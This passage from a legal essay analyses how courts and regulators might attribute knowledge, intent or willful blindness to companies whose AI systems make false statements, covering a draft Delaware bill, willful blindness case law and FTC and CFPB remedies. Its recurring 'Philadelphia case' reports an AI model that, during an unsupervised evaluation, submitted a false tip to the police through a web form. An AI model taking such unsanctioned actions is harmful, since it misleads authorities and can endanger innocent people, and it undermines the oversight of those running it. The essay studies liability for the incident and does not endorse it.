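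In the Philadelphia case, this approach would lead to an acquittal on a charge of knowingly making a false report, because recklessness is not enough for that offence. If an endangerment statute existed, Anthropic might be guilty under it, but only if unsupervised form-filling created a serious enough risk. A tip caught by a spam filter is weak evidence of such a risk, although a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

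### Reading the design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want to reach the people behind the system, but through its technical records. They call their method a "permeable" fiction. A company's legal personality can shield its owners, whereas their fiction is supposed to let a court look through the AI system to the choices that shaped it. They match three features of the system to three elements of fault:

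- the goals it pursues are evidence of intent;
- its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what its makers could foresee; and
- its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

The method is most useful when the goal itself is incriminating. If a developer rewards a model for getting around copyright protection, the reward function is nearly conclusive evidence that the developer intended that result. A general goal, such as maximizing engagement, is evidence only of recklessness or negligence. The lender's goal was customer satisfaction, so its records would not show an intention to deceive.

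The safeguards are a more promising source of evidence. Mukherjee and Chang borrow a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For the lender, a 2% chance of a $300 loss comes to $6 per conversation, or $600,000 over 100,000 conversations. Checking 200 conversations against the loan contract would have taken a few hours. The lender clearly fails this test, which confirms the negligence claim but does not establish fraud.

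Their treatment of foresight is more controversial. They argue that a model's training data gives it *embedded knowledge*, and that a developer who trains a model on documents about a risk should not be able to plead ignorance of it. The argument works well for a system's own warnings, such as a log entry that flags an answer as probably false, but badly for training data, which may include a large part of the public internet. That data probably includes a page about early repayment fees, but this does not mean the developer should have foreseen that this lender's chatbot would misstate this fee.

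In the Philadelphia case, the model's assigned goal was to perform example tasks, which is unrelated to deceiving the police. Its training data almost certainly contained material about false reports and the harm they do. The strongest evidence concerns safeguards. Anthropic's instructions ruled out several kinds of risky action but did not cover forms, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later fix like this to prove carelessness, though they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible. Again the evidence supports negligence rather than knowledge.

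### Following the human intentions

A newer argument starts from how engineers build these systems. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that machine learning cannot begin until a person chooses an *objective function*, the mathematical target for training. The developer then selects data and corrects the model's behavior, the deployer writes instructions and picks an audience, the user types a prompt, and someone should watch for harm afterwards. Hilbert concludes that every output can be traced to human intentions, and that responsibility should follow them.

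He grades the responsibility by how specific each intention was. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face intends that number to come up, while someone who makes a fair die intends only the range of possible results. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose makers chose the odds but not the result of any throw. They are therefore responsible for the odds, including the small chance of a harmful output, and their degree of fault depends on what they knew or should have known about that chance.

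This explains misleading outputs better than the idea that the machine has its own plans. It also explains why the lender cannot escape liability by pointing to the chatbot's unpredictability, since the lender chose to have an unpredictable system deal with its customers. Hilbert thinks the chain of intentions would break only if a system could replace its own goals with ones that did not come from human input, and no current system can do that.

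But people can intend every step that leads to a result without intending the result. Parents intend to have a child and teach it to speak, but they don't intend the child's first lie. Hilbert accepts this, so his grading usually ends in recklessness or negligence. He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for people to deny intending the means they use to reach a chosen end. Justice Edelman relied on the same principle against Captain Cook College, but it does not apply to the lender, because nobody there chose the false answer as a means to anything.

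The Philadelphia case is unusually simple under this approach because one company filled nearly every role. Anthropic trained the model, set up the test, wrote the instructions and was responsible for monitoring the results, so it bears all of the responsibility. But its level of fault depends on the choices its people made, and none of them chose to lie to the police.

### Delaware's draft presumptions

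None of these methods turns carelessness into knowledge. A legislature could do so directly, and a draft bill in Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated, would. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in a version dated June 2, would create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. A single owner, a person or a Delaware business, would supply the money. The owner could not use the company for banking and would at first have to operate it within a supervised trial program.

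Section 81-103 deals with the company's state of mind. Under subsection (e), the AI agent and the company "are presumed to know" any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its "structure, abilities, and training". Under subsection (f), the agent is presumed to have intended every act it took and the consequences "that would be reasonably foreseeable to an ordinarily prudent individual".

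"Possesses" and "retains" are fairly easy to defend, since a chatbot with the loan contract in its instructions had the fee available when it answered. The words "can derive" cover much more. Logicians call the assumption that someone knows everything that follows from what they know *logical omniscience*. It is a well-known defect in mathematical models of knowledge, because it implies that anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic knows every theorem about numbers.

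The same defect would affect companies in practice. Suppose an AI manager holds 1,000 documents. They form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might contain a contradiction that the system could find if asked to compare the two. Under subsection (e), the company would be presumed to know about every such contradiction from the day it received the documents. The draft doesn't limit how long the derivation may take or how much it may cost, whereas Perrier's formula for corporate knowledge at least includes a reference time. Better models can derive more, so a company would "know" more each time it upgraded its software, even if it received no new facts.

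The two presumptions are harsher in combination. A clerk who misreads the correct fee schedule and tells a customer that repayment is free has made a mistake, not committed fraud. If an AI manager made the same mistake, the draft would presume that the company knew the correct fee, because the agent possessed that information, and that the agent intended the customer's false belief and the resulting loss, because both were foreseeable. Knowledge and intent separate fraud from error, and the draft would presume both in almost every case where the system had the right information and gave the wrong answer.

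A company could avoid that result if it could rebut the presumptions, but section 81-103 does not explain how. Subsection (d), on public filings, uses the stronger word "deemed", which usually means that no contrary evidence is allowed. Subsections (e) and (f) use "presumed", which suggests that a company may bring evidence against them, as it ordinarily could with a presumption in a civil case. But subsection (a), which defines knowledge, refers to facts that a person is "deemed to know" under (d) *or* (e), so a claimant could argue that the presumption of knowledge is conclusive too. The intent presumption in (f) has no such cross-reference, so it is probably rebuttable.

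A presumption of knowledge causes trouble whether it is conclusive or rebuttable. If it is conclusive, the law treats the company as omniscient about its own data. If it is rebuttable, the company has to prove that its AI agent did *not* know something the agent could have worked out. To judge that proof, a court would need a test for what an AI system knows, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers who tried to establish what Mythos 5 believed got different answers from its words and its actions.

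A rebuttable presumption still has one advantage: it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the logs. The company could show, for instance, that the model gave the same wrong fee to everyone who asked, however they worded the question, which would suggest an error rather than a concealed fact. Hilbert suggests a presumption that is easier to disprove. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, he would presume it was defective unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Courts already know how to judge evidence about care and design.

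The draft would also normally shield the owner from liability for the company's debts, and for its acts under agency law, as long as the company had adequate capital when it acted. The owner would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or by allowing business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" favors victims because it includes violations that the person merely should have known about. Still, a presumption about what the *agent* knew would not by itself make the owner liable. If the owner were not liable and the company owed 2,000 customers a total of $600,000 but had only $200,000, the customers would get back a third of their losses.

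Roman law had a similar arrangement for enslaved people, who could not be parties to a lawsuit but often ran businesses. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, while a master who had only provided a fund, called the *peculium*, was liable up to its value. The Delaware draft would put an AI company's owner in roughly the second master's position. The size of the fund would therefore be very important to anyone dealing with the company, and the draft lets Delaware's Secretary of State set the minimum.

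The lender's borrowers could not have used these rules during the trial program anyway, because the draft allows a participating company to test its AI agent only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity and not an individual. Participants would remain subject to Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws.

Of all the approaches, the draft's presumptions come closest to fitting the Philadelphia tip. Suppose a Delaware AI company had been running the model instead of Anthropic. The model could have worked out in one or two short steps that its tip was false, because it is software that had not been on any street, and the page it was reading contained no description to match. The worry about remote and computationally demanding derivations therefore doesn't apply. The draft also presumes that the model intended to submit the form, and a prudent person would foresee that the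 police might waste time on it. A civil court could reasonably make the company explain itself.

A criminal court could not treat an AI system as if it had knowledge and intent. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge in a homicide case told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because jurors might have thought it settled the question of intent or required the defendant to disprove intent. Delaware's subsection (f) is nearly the same presumption, and so is the one Ayres and Balkin recommend. A jury may still *infer* knowledge from the circumstances, but a prosecutor who asked for this in Philadelphia would have to say whose knowledge the jury was inferring. If it was the model's, the jury would have to decide whether a model can know anything. If it was the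 knowledge of the staff who wrote the instructions, the jury would want to know whether they had suspected something like this might happen.

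## When is a company's choice not to look as bad as knowing?

Under a doctrine called *willful blindness*, American courts often treat people as if they knew a fact when they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine can apply to employees who suspect that their company's AI system is making false statements and choose not to check. The lender's customers might be able to use it, because the product manager cancelled an audit that would probably have shown what the chatbot was telling people.

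### The driver who did not look

The best-known American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend, then offered $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend declined. According to Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Jewell looked the car over briefly and reasoned that if he couldn't find anything, customs agents wouldn't either. They found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

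Jewell was guilty only if he possessed the drug "knowingly", and he testified that he had not known it was there. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if this was true, provided he was ignorant only because he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction, mainly on the grounds that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. It also expected drug couriers to take advantage of any rule that excused them for not looking.

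Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he has done nothing wrong unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy would have told the jurors that they could convict Jewell only if he was aware that the car very probably contained drugs, and that he was not guilty if he actually believed it did not.

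He took both points from section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe the opposite. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) contains the same rule for crimes in that state. This rule is much narrower than Delaware's draft bill on AI companies, which would presume that a company knows whatever its system could work out.

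Kennedy's two points are now standard in the Ninth Circuit, the court that outvoted him. Its model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### The two-part test

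The test that most American lawyers now cite comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favorable opinion. Pentalpha sold the fryers to an American company, and SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging others to infringe the patent, a claim that required proof that Pentalpha knew about the infringement.

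Justice Samuel Alito set out two requirements. The defendant must personally believe there is a "high probability" that the fact is true, and must take "deliberate actions" to avoid finding out. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", and the Supreme Court considered that too weak on both points. Pentalpha still lost, because the Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

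*Global-Tech* was a civil case, and the Court saw no reason to limit the doctrine to prosecutions. It also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The difference is easiest to see if the lender's product manager sends the same one-line message cancelling the audit in three states of mind.

| What she thinks about the chatbot | Why she cancels the audit | Level of fault |
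|---|---|---|
| It has not occurred to her that it might be misstating the fee | To save money | Negligence |
| There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that it is telling borrowers repayment is free | To save money | Recklessness |
| It is almost certainly telling borrowers repayment is free | So that nobody can confirm it | Willful blindness |

Since the message is identical in every version, a court would need other evidence of what she was thinking, such as what she had read that week and what she told colleagues about the audit.

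### Is it really as bad as knowing?

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines a chief executive who correctly suspects that managers at his car company are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the subject to him again, and to keep away from any engineers who might know. Sarch thinks a court should be able to punish the executive as if he had known about the fraud.

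The reasoning behind this is the *equal culpability thesis*, which says that someone who commits a prohibited act while willfully ignorant of an incriminating fact is at least as culpable as someone who knows the fact and commits the same act in the same circumstances. Sarch accepts the thesis only in some cases. He measures culpability by how little regard an action shows for the interests the law protects.

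Agule explains how Sarch closes the gap between recklessness and knowledge. The willfully ignorant person both takes a risk and breaches a duty to find out more about it. The duty arises only once a person has a suspicion. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* gives the example of a shopper who suspects the trainers they are buying are stolen. If checking would have been easy and there was no good reason not to, the two wrongs together may be as bad as acting with knowledge.

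Kennedy, dissenting again 35 years after *Jewell*, compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. He thought it was not obvious that they are equally bad, and that the answer may depend on why the second lawyer avoided finding out. He also argued that even if the two states of mind are equally blameworthy, a judge has no authority to substitute one for the other when the statute says "knowing".

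That second objection rests on the *principle of legality*, under which the state may punish people only for what the law has already prohibited. Husak and Callender develop it at length in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*. According to Agule, they would make failing to inform oneself a separate crime. Agule asks why courts should pretend that the defendant knew. If a reckless version of the crime exists, a judge can impose a heavier sentence for an especially bad case of recklessness. If none exists, as seems to be true of the drug offence in *Jewell*, the pretense criminalizes conduct the law had not prohibited.

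Agule's other objection matters more for chatbots. Suppose Jewell had collected the car in Ensenada, more than 100 kilometers from the border, and had no way of finding the hidden drugs. Several times during the drive, he thinks the car probably contains something illegal, and each time he keeps going. If two wrongs can together be as bad as knowing, a long series of reckless decisions should be too. But Agule thinks convicting this driver of a crime that requires knowledge goes too far.

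A chatbot that runs all year is like the drive from Ensenada, because a manager with a moderate suspicion has a new chance to act on it every working day. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, would accept at least part of the consequence that Agule rejects. He proposes that *repeatedly* and recklessly allowing one's ignorance to continue can count as knowledge. His main reason is that lawyers, accountants and other professionals have strong incentives not to notice their clients' frauds. His proposal would cover many more companies than *Global-Tech* does. Agule's objection seems right for criminal cases, where the label matters as much as the amount of blame. It is weaker in a civil claim, where the customers only want their money back.

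### A lower standard for government money

In the False Claims Act, the statute at issue in *Science Applications*, Congress avoided most of the legality problem by defining "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a defendant who violates the Act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty.

*United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned two pharmacy chains' claims to government health programs, which often limited what they paid for a drug to its "usual and customary" price. The chains allegedly gave many customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices, while believing that the discounted prices were the correct ones to report. A lower court ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail prices. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected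 that approach and held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, even if someone else might have made the same mistake honestly.

Under this rule, if a company's own staff thought its AI system was unreliable, the company cannot rely on an expert who testifies years later that a reasonable company would have trusted the system. But the rule protects a naive company that sincerely trusted a bad system, at least from a finding of deliberate ignorance.

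The Court said that a person is deliberately ignorant under the Act if they are aware of a "substantial risk" of falsity and intentionally avoid checking. That is a lower standard than the "high probability" required in *Global-Tech*.

| Rule | How likely the defendant must think the fact is | Must the defendant avoid finding out? |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code* | High probability, with no actual belief to the contrary | No |
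| *Global-Tech* | High probability | Yes |
| False Claims Act, deliberate ignorance | Substantial risk | Yes |
| False Claims Act, reckless disregard | Substantial and unjustifiable risk | No |

Sarch thinks the Code's version is wrong in two ways. It may not cover a person who sees a 30% or 40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and carefully avoids opening it, because that chance may not be "high", even though the person is willfully ignorant. It may also treat a person as knowing who sees a 60% chance but has no way to check, and so has avoided nothing.

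Under the False Claims Act, almost anyone who is deliberately ignorant is also reckless, so deliberate ignorance adds little as a separate category. Gillespie (2025) uses this overlap to argue that recklessness under the Act should be objective, which would cover a company that failed to notice an obvious risk. The Supreme Court left open the possibility of an objective standard in a footnote in *SuperValu*.

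The Act does not help the lender's borrowers, because they lost their own money, not the government's. But suppose the lender also makes government-guaranteed loans and uses an AI system to prepare its claims when borrowers default. The system overstates 250 claims by $1,000 each. A manager who thought there was a one-in-three chance of such errors, and cancelled a check for them to avoid finding out, probably did not see a "high probability" of errors but may well have seen a "substantial risk". The lender would then owe $750,000, plus at least $1.25 million in penalties if each claim carried the $5,000 minimum in the 2010 text.

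### Which fact must she suspect?

A company often knows the facts about its product but not what its chatbot says about them, whereas a human speaker knows what they said but may not know whether it is true. The product manager presumably knows that borrowers pay a fee to repay early, but she has not seen what the chatbot tells them about it. For her choice not to look to be as bad as knowing, she must therefore think it highly probable that the chatbot is making a particular statement about the fee.

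That fact must be more specific than the fact that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. Everyone who deploys a language model knows it makes mistakes, so otherwise they would all meet the first requirement at launch, and the test would become the "known risk" standard that the Supreme Court rejected. But the customers shouldn't have to prove that she thought a particular borrower had received the false answer on a particular day. The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Jewell* that a courier can be guilty without knowing *which* drug is in the car.

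The best candidate, which lies between these two, is that the chatbot is telling borrowers early repayment is free. She could be almost certain of this even if she thought it happened in only one conversation in fifty.

Warnings help to prove that a defendant suspected a fact only if they are about as specific as that fact. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case described by Just Security, two dogs killed a neighbor after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. Those warnings were about the same dogs, and they helped to convict the owner. The warnings in the prosecution of FedEx over illegal online pharmacies were more general. Before prosecutors dropped the case, the judge asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had dealt with the company regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

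The lender's complaints show how much the wording matters. Suppose the manager starts with a 10% suspicion that the chatbot is misstating the fee. She thinks fee complaints have an 80% chance of rising if the chatbot is misstating it and a 20% chance if it isn't, since customers dislike fees anyway. When complaints rise, her suspicion should increase to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. That is enough for recklessness but probably not for willful blindness.

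Suppose several complaints quote the chatbot as writing that repayment is free. If an accurate chatbot would lead to such complaints only 1% of the time, her suspicion should rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.009), or about 90%. Notice letters like those in *Starbuck v. Google* can have a similar effect because they identify a specific false statement. But the test depends on what she actually believed, and the calculation is only evidence of that, because someone who reads 50 such complaints may still sincerely think the customers misunderstood.

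### What counts as avoiding the truth?

Cancelling an audit is the clearest example of choosing not to look, but only if the audit would have covered the suspected fact. An audit of the chatbot's response times would not have covered fees, so cancelling it could not have been a way to avoid learning about them.

Ignoring complaints is a less clear case, because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate "actions" and leaving an email unopened is hardly an action. But the Court cited with approval an earlier decision under which intentionally failing to investigate can count as deliberate ignorance. Sarch's definition also covers a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps. If a manager sets up a filter to delete every complaint that mentions the chatbot, a jury would readily call that an action.

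Missing logs are usually weak evidence of willful blindness. Many companies delete conversations to protect customers' privacy, and they may have adopted the policy before anyone suspected a problem. A company without logs can still test its chatbot by asking it questions. Turning off logging the week after the first specific complaint would be much more suspicious, especially if the company kept storing its other customer records.

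Buying a model without asking the developer for test results is even weaker evidence that the lender chose not to learn of the fee error. The developer has probably never tested whether its model states this lender's fee correctly, so the lender avoided no relevant information by not asking. A closer parallel to the deep-fryer case would be a lender that hires an outside firm to certify its chatbot but withholds the complaints about fees. Like the opinion of Pentalpha's lawyer, the certificate would be unreliable because it was based on incomplete information.

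### The cancelled audit, decided both ways

Suppose the customers' lawyers find that the manager had read several complaints quoting the chatbot. She wrote to a colleague that it was "obviously" telling people repayment was free and that she didn't want a report saying so. She also asked the support team to stop sending her transcripts. The audit would have taken two people an afternoon. A jury could easily find that she believed there was a high probability the chatbot was misleading customers and that she deliberately avoided confirming it. Under *respondeat superior*, her state of mind would count as the lender's.

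The customers would then have a strong civil fraud claim, because the lender meant borrowers to rely on the chatbot's answers. A prosecutor charging wire fraud would still have to prove an intent to defraud. Willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and Sarch argues that no kind of culpable ignorance is enough by itself to treat someone as having acted on purpose. The prosecutor would need more evidence, such as a message in which the manager welcomed the false answer's effect on the satisfaction scores.

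In the other version, the complaints say only that the lender's fees are too high. The manager cut the $40,000 audit along with five other projects that week. She kept reading the transcripts that reached her, but none happened to contain the false answer. She was careless, but the lender is not willfully blind. The original example is closer to this version because nothing in it shows that she connected the complaints with the chatbot.

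A mixed motive would be harder to judge. If she strongly suspected the false answer but also needed to save $40,000, the result could depend on where the trial took place. In the Ninth Circuit, the government does not have to prove that she stayed ignorant to give herself a defense. But the judge may tell jurors that a person who failed to investigate for another reason, such as fear for their safety, did not act deliberately. According to Sarch, some other federal appeals courts do require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant to avoid liability.

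That requirement looks too strict for companies. *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026), a study of how a university persistently dismissed warnings, describes earlier research on why people keep themselves or others from knowing things. Their reasons include avoiding liability, but also protecting relationships and sparing themselves discomfort and anxiety. A manager who cancels an audit because she dreads telling her boss about a failed launch has still avoided the truth on purpose.

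### The incentive not to test

If a lender tests its chatbot, customers who sue can usually demand to see the resulting documents. The lender can avoid creating this evidence by not testing, and it is willfully blind only if somebody there already strongly suspected that the chatbot was misleading customers. A company that cares only about fraud claims may therefore be safest if it avoids suspicion as well as knowledge, by keeping complaints away from employees who might recognize the problem.

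The problem affects careful companies too. Suppose the lender runs the audit, finds the 2% error rate and reduces it to 0.1%. About 100 customers a year will still be told that repayment is free, though total losses will fall from $600,000 to $30,000. But the lender now has a report showing that false answers are practically certain over the year. A rival that has never tested its chatbot can mislead 2,000 people and truthfully deny knowing about any of them.

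Recklessness rules deal with this fairly well, because a person is reckless only if the risk is *unjustifiable*, and a risk that a company has reduced by 95% may be justified. Under a knowledge rule, which has no such exception, the careful lender would have to argue that it did not intend anyone to rely on the remaining errors. It could support that argument by warning borrowers to check the fee and refunding those who were misled. The argument would be weak if the lender had filed the report away and done nothing else.

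Negligence law weakens the incentive to stay ignorant because customers can recover money for a company's failure to test. Strict liability would weaken it further by making ignorance irrelevant. But the incentive remains where a claim or charge requires knowledge.

### Proposals for changing the incentive

Perrier proposes that courts treat a decision not to run a cheap search, or to skip the standard checks on an AI system, as a measurable choice that can support a finding of willful blindness. He also thinks AI may change what courts expect of company boards, which already have a duty to maintain reasonable reporting systems. A board's claim of ignorance is weaker when software could have found the fact in milliseconds than when finding it would have taken archivists months.

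The cost of a check is useful evidence only for the second half of the *Global-Tech* test, which requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. If the check was nearly free, the manager can't plausibly claim she skipped it to save money, but she may still have skipped it because it never occurred to her that anything was wrong. A statutory duty to test would avoid this difficulty by making the omission itself a violation, so nobody would have to pretend that the company knew. That is close to the separate offence that Husak and Callender prefer.

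Another answer is to protect the test results. In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that test themselves for illegal credit discrimination. Applicants and regulators generally cannot obtain or use the results of a qualifying test to prove a violation if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely problem. The privilege does not cover false statements about fees, but a legislature could create a similar one for chatbot tests. The corrective action condition is essential because without it, a lender could discover the 2% error rate, leave the chatbot running and keep the proof from the people being misled.

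A court could also presume that missing records were unfavorable to the company. Federal judges may already tell jurors to presume this about lost electronic records, but only if the party that lost them should have kept them for a lawsuit and intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule does not cover a company that never recorded its chatbot's conversations and had no reason to expect a lawsuit. The Justice Department's December 2026 guidance covers more companies but has a milder effect, since it only suggests that prosecutors consider whether a decision not to store conversations was reasonable.

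Any such presumption should match what the missing records would have shown. Chat logs would show how often the chatbot gave the false answer, so a court could reasonably accept the customers' estimate if the lender had no good reason for deleting them. Presuming knowledge from their absence would go beyond what the logs could have shown, since they would not record whether anyone at the lender had read them. It would also apply to companies that deleted conversations to protect privacy.

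Gillespie's objective standard would change the incentive more directly, though only for claims on government money. If a company were reckless whenever it missed an obvious risk, its staff would gain nothing by avoiding suspicion. But liability for a risk that nobody noticed is close to liability for negligence, and the False Claims Act would triple the damages.

### When one employee suspects and another avoids

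Suppose the lender's head of customer support has read the complaints and is almost sure that the chatbot is misstating the fee. He tells nobody because he is busy. The product manager, who suspects nothing, cancels the audit to save money. One of the lender's employees has the required suspicion, but a different one prevented the discovery.

Together, these do not amount to willful blindness. Deliberate avoidance means acting *in order* not to learn a particular fact, which requires already having that fact in mind. The manager was not avoiding anything. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Science Applications* supports the same result, because the court refused to find deliberate ignorance by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees.

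The answer changes if the head of support hides the complaints to keep the manager from finding out. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, a court may treat the company as having the missing knowledge. A court in the United States would often not need this argument, since it could attribute the head of support's own willful blindness to the lender. The argument would matter more in England, where he may be too junior for his state of mind to count and the prosecutor needs to prove the knowledge of the director he kept uninformed. But it would be harsh to hold the lender responsible for what its director did not know if he deceived her to protect himself and harmed the lender as well as its customers.

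Senior people can also arrange a company so that suspicion never reaches anyone able to check. Teichman, Gummadi and colleagues examine how organizations can use their structure to compartmentalize information. If an executive who suspected the false answer ordered the support team to stop sharing complaints with the people who run the chatbot, that deliberate step and the executive's suspicion would together meet the test. If the lender had separated the two teams years earlier for ordinary reasons, nobody would have been trying to avoid finding out. The customers could still argue that the lender was negligent to run a chatbot without assigning anyone to read complaints about it.

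## How does consumer protection law deal with deception that nobody intended?

To win a fraud claim against the lender, a customer has to show that someone there knew, or strongly suspected, that the chatbot was misstating the fee. Consumer protection law starts instead from what the customer would have understood. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Act doesn't define "deceptive", so the FTC worked out a definition case by case.

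### The FTC's deception test

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress summarizing the agency's cases, set out the three-part test that the FTC still uses. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

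The test does not depend on what the company knew or wanted. In *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, calls this principle well settled. The FTC doesn't have to find a deceived customer either, because a likelihood of deception is enough.

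The lender's chatbot fails this test badly. It told borrowers that early repayment was free, and a reasonable borrower would believe a lender's answer about its own fee. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it has often found cost claims material. It makes no difference that these borrowers had already taken out their loans. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which matter only to someone who already has the car.

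Under the 1983 statement, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The lender might argue that 2% of its chatbot's conversations is too few to qualify. But the phrase is about statements that different people understand differently, and everyone who read "early repayment is free" would have understood it the same way. The FTC can bring a case only if it is in the public interest, so it would probably ignore one wrong answer, but it would be more likely to act on 2,000.

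Intent can still make a case easier to prove. If a company meant to convey a particular message, the FTC presumes that consumers were reasonable to understand it that way. If the company knew or should have known a claim was false, the FTC presumes the claim was material. The FTC needs neither presumption against the lender, because the chatbot's answer was explicit and concerned a price.

Customers cannot sue under the Act, and it does not give the FTC authority over banks. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes that the lender is not a bank.

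### Where state of mind comes back

The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice whether or not anyone there intended to deceive, but the company generally pays no civil penalty for a first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act.

A company that violates an existing FTC order can owe a penalty even if it did not know it was violating the order. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If such an order had covered the lender's chatbot, 2,000 false answers could in theory have cost the lender about $106 million. A judge would set the actual amount, however, and could consider good faith.

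Without an existing order, the FTC usually has to prove knowledge to get a penalty. It can seek one from a company that breaks one of its trade regulation rules with actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that the rule forbids the practice. Implied knowledge is close to negligence. In *United States v. National Financial Services* (1996), a debt collection case, an appeals court asked what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known. The cancelled audit and rising complaints would count against the lender here, but only if an FTC rule covered the chatbot's answer.

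The FTC can also penalize a company for a practice that the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. The company must actually know that the practice is unlawful, so the FTC mails notices describing its earlier decisions. In 2021 it sent one about fake reviews and endorsements to more than 700 companies. Settlements don't count as earlier decisions, which limits this power in AI cases. According to TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), none of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits by March 2026. The FTC would therefore have to rely on older cases about misstated prices.

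Refunds are even harder to get. For decades the FTC asked courts to order them under section 13(b) of the Act, which allows a "permanent injunction". In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a group of payday lenders had misled borrowers about what they would have to repay, and the trial court ordered the lenders to pay $1.27 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorize such monetary relief.

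The FTC can still use section 19. If the company broke a trade rule, a court can order refunds without any finding of dishonesty. Otherwise the FTC must first obtain a final order in its own proceedings, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". This standard is objective, so the FTC doesn't have to show what the product manager thought. But a reasonable person who saw a vague rise in complaints about fees might have concluded that the chatbot was unreliable without thinking the lender dishonest. On the original facts, the FTC could probably prove deception and still be unable to recover the customers' $600,000.

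Congress gave broader powers to another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010. The Bureau's law also bans deception in consumer finance without requiring intent, and courts can order refunds under it whatever the company's state of mind. Before adjustment for inflation, its penalties are up to $5,000 a day for any violation, $25,000 a day for a reckless one and $1 million a day for a knowing one. Over a year, the lender's maximum would be about $1.8 million if it was careless, $9.1 million if it was reckless and $365 million if it acted knowingly.

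| Remedy | State of mind required | Is it available against the lender? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order to stop | None | Yes |
| FTC penalty for breaking an existing order | None | Only if an order already covers the chatbot |
| FTC penalty for breaking a trade rule | Actual or fairly implied knowledge | Only if a rule covers the answer |
| FTC penalty based on another company's case | Actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful | Very unlikely |
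| FTC refunds where no rule was broken | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent | Probably not |
| CFPB refunds | None | Yes |
| CFPB penalties | None for the lowest tier | Yes, rising with fault |

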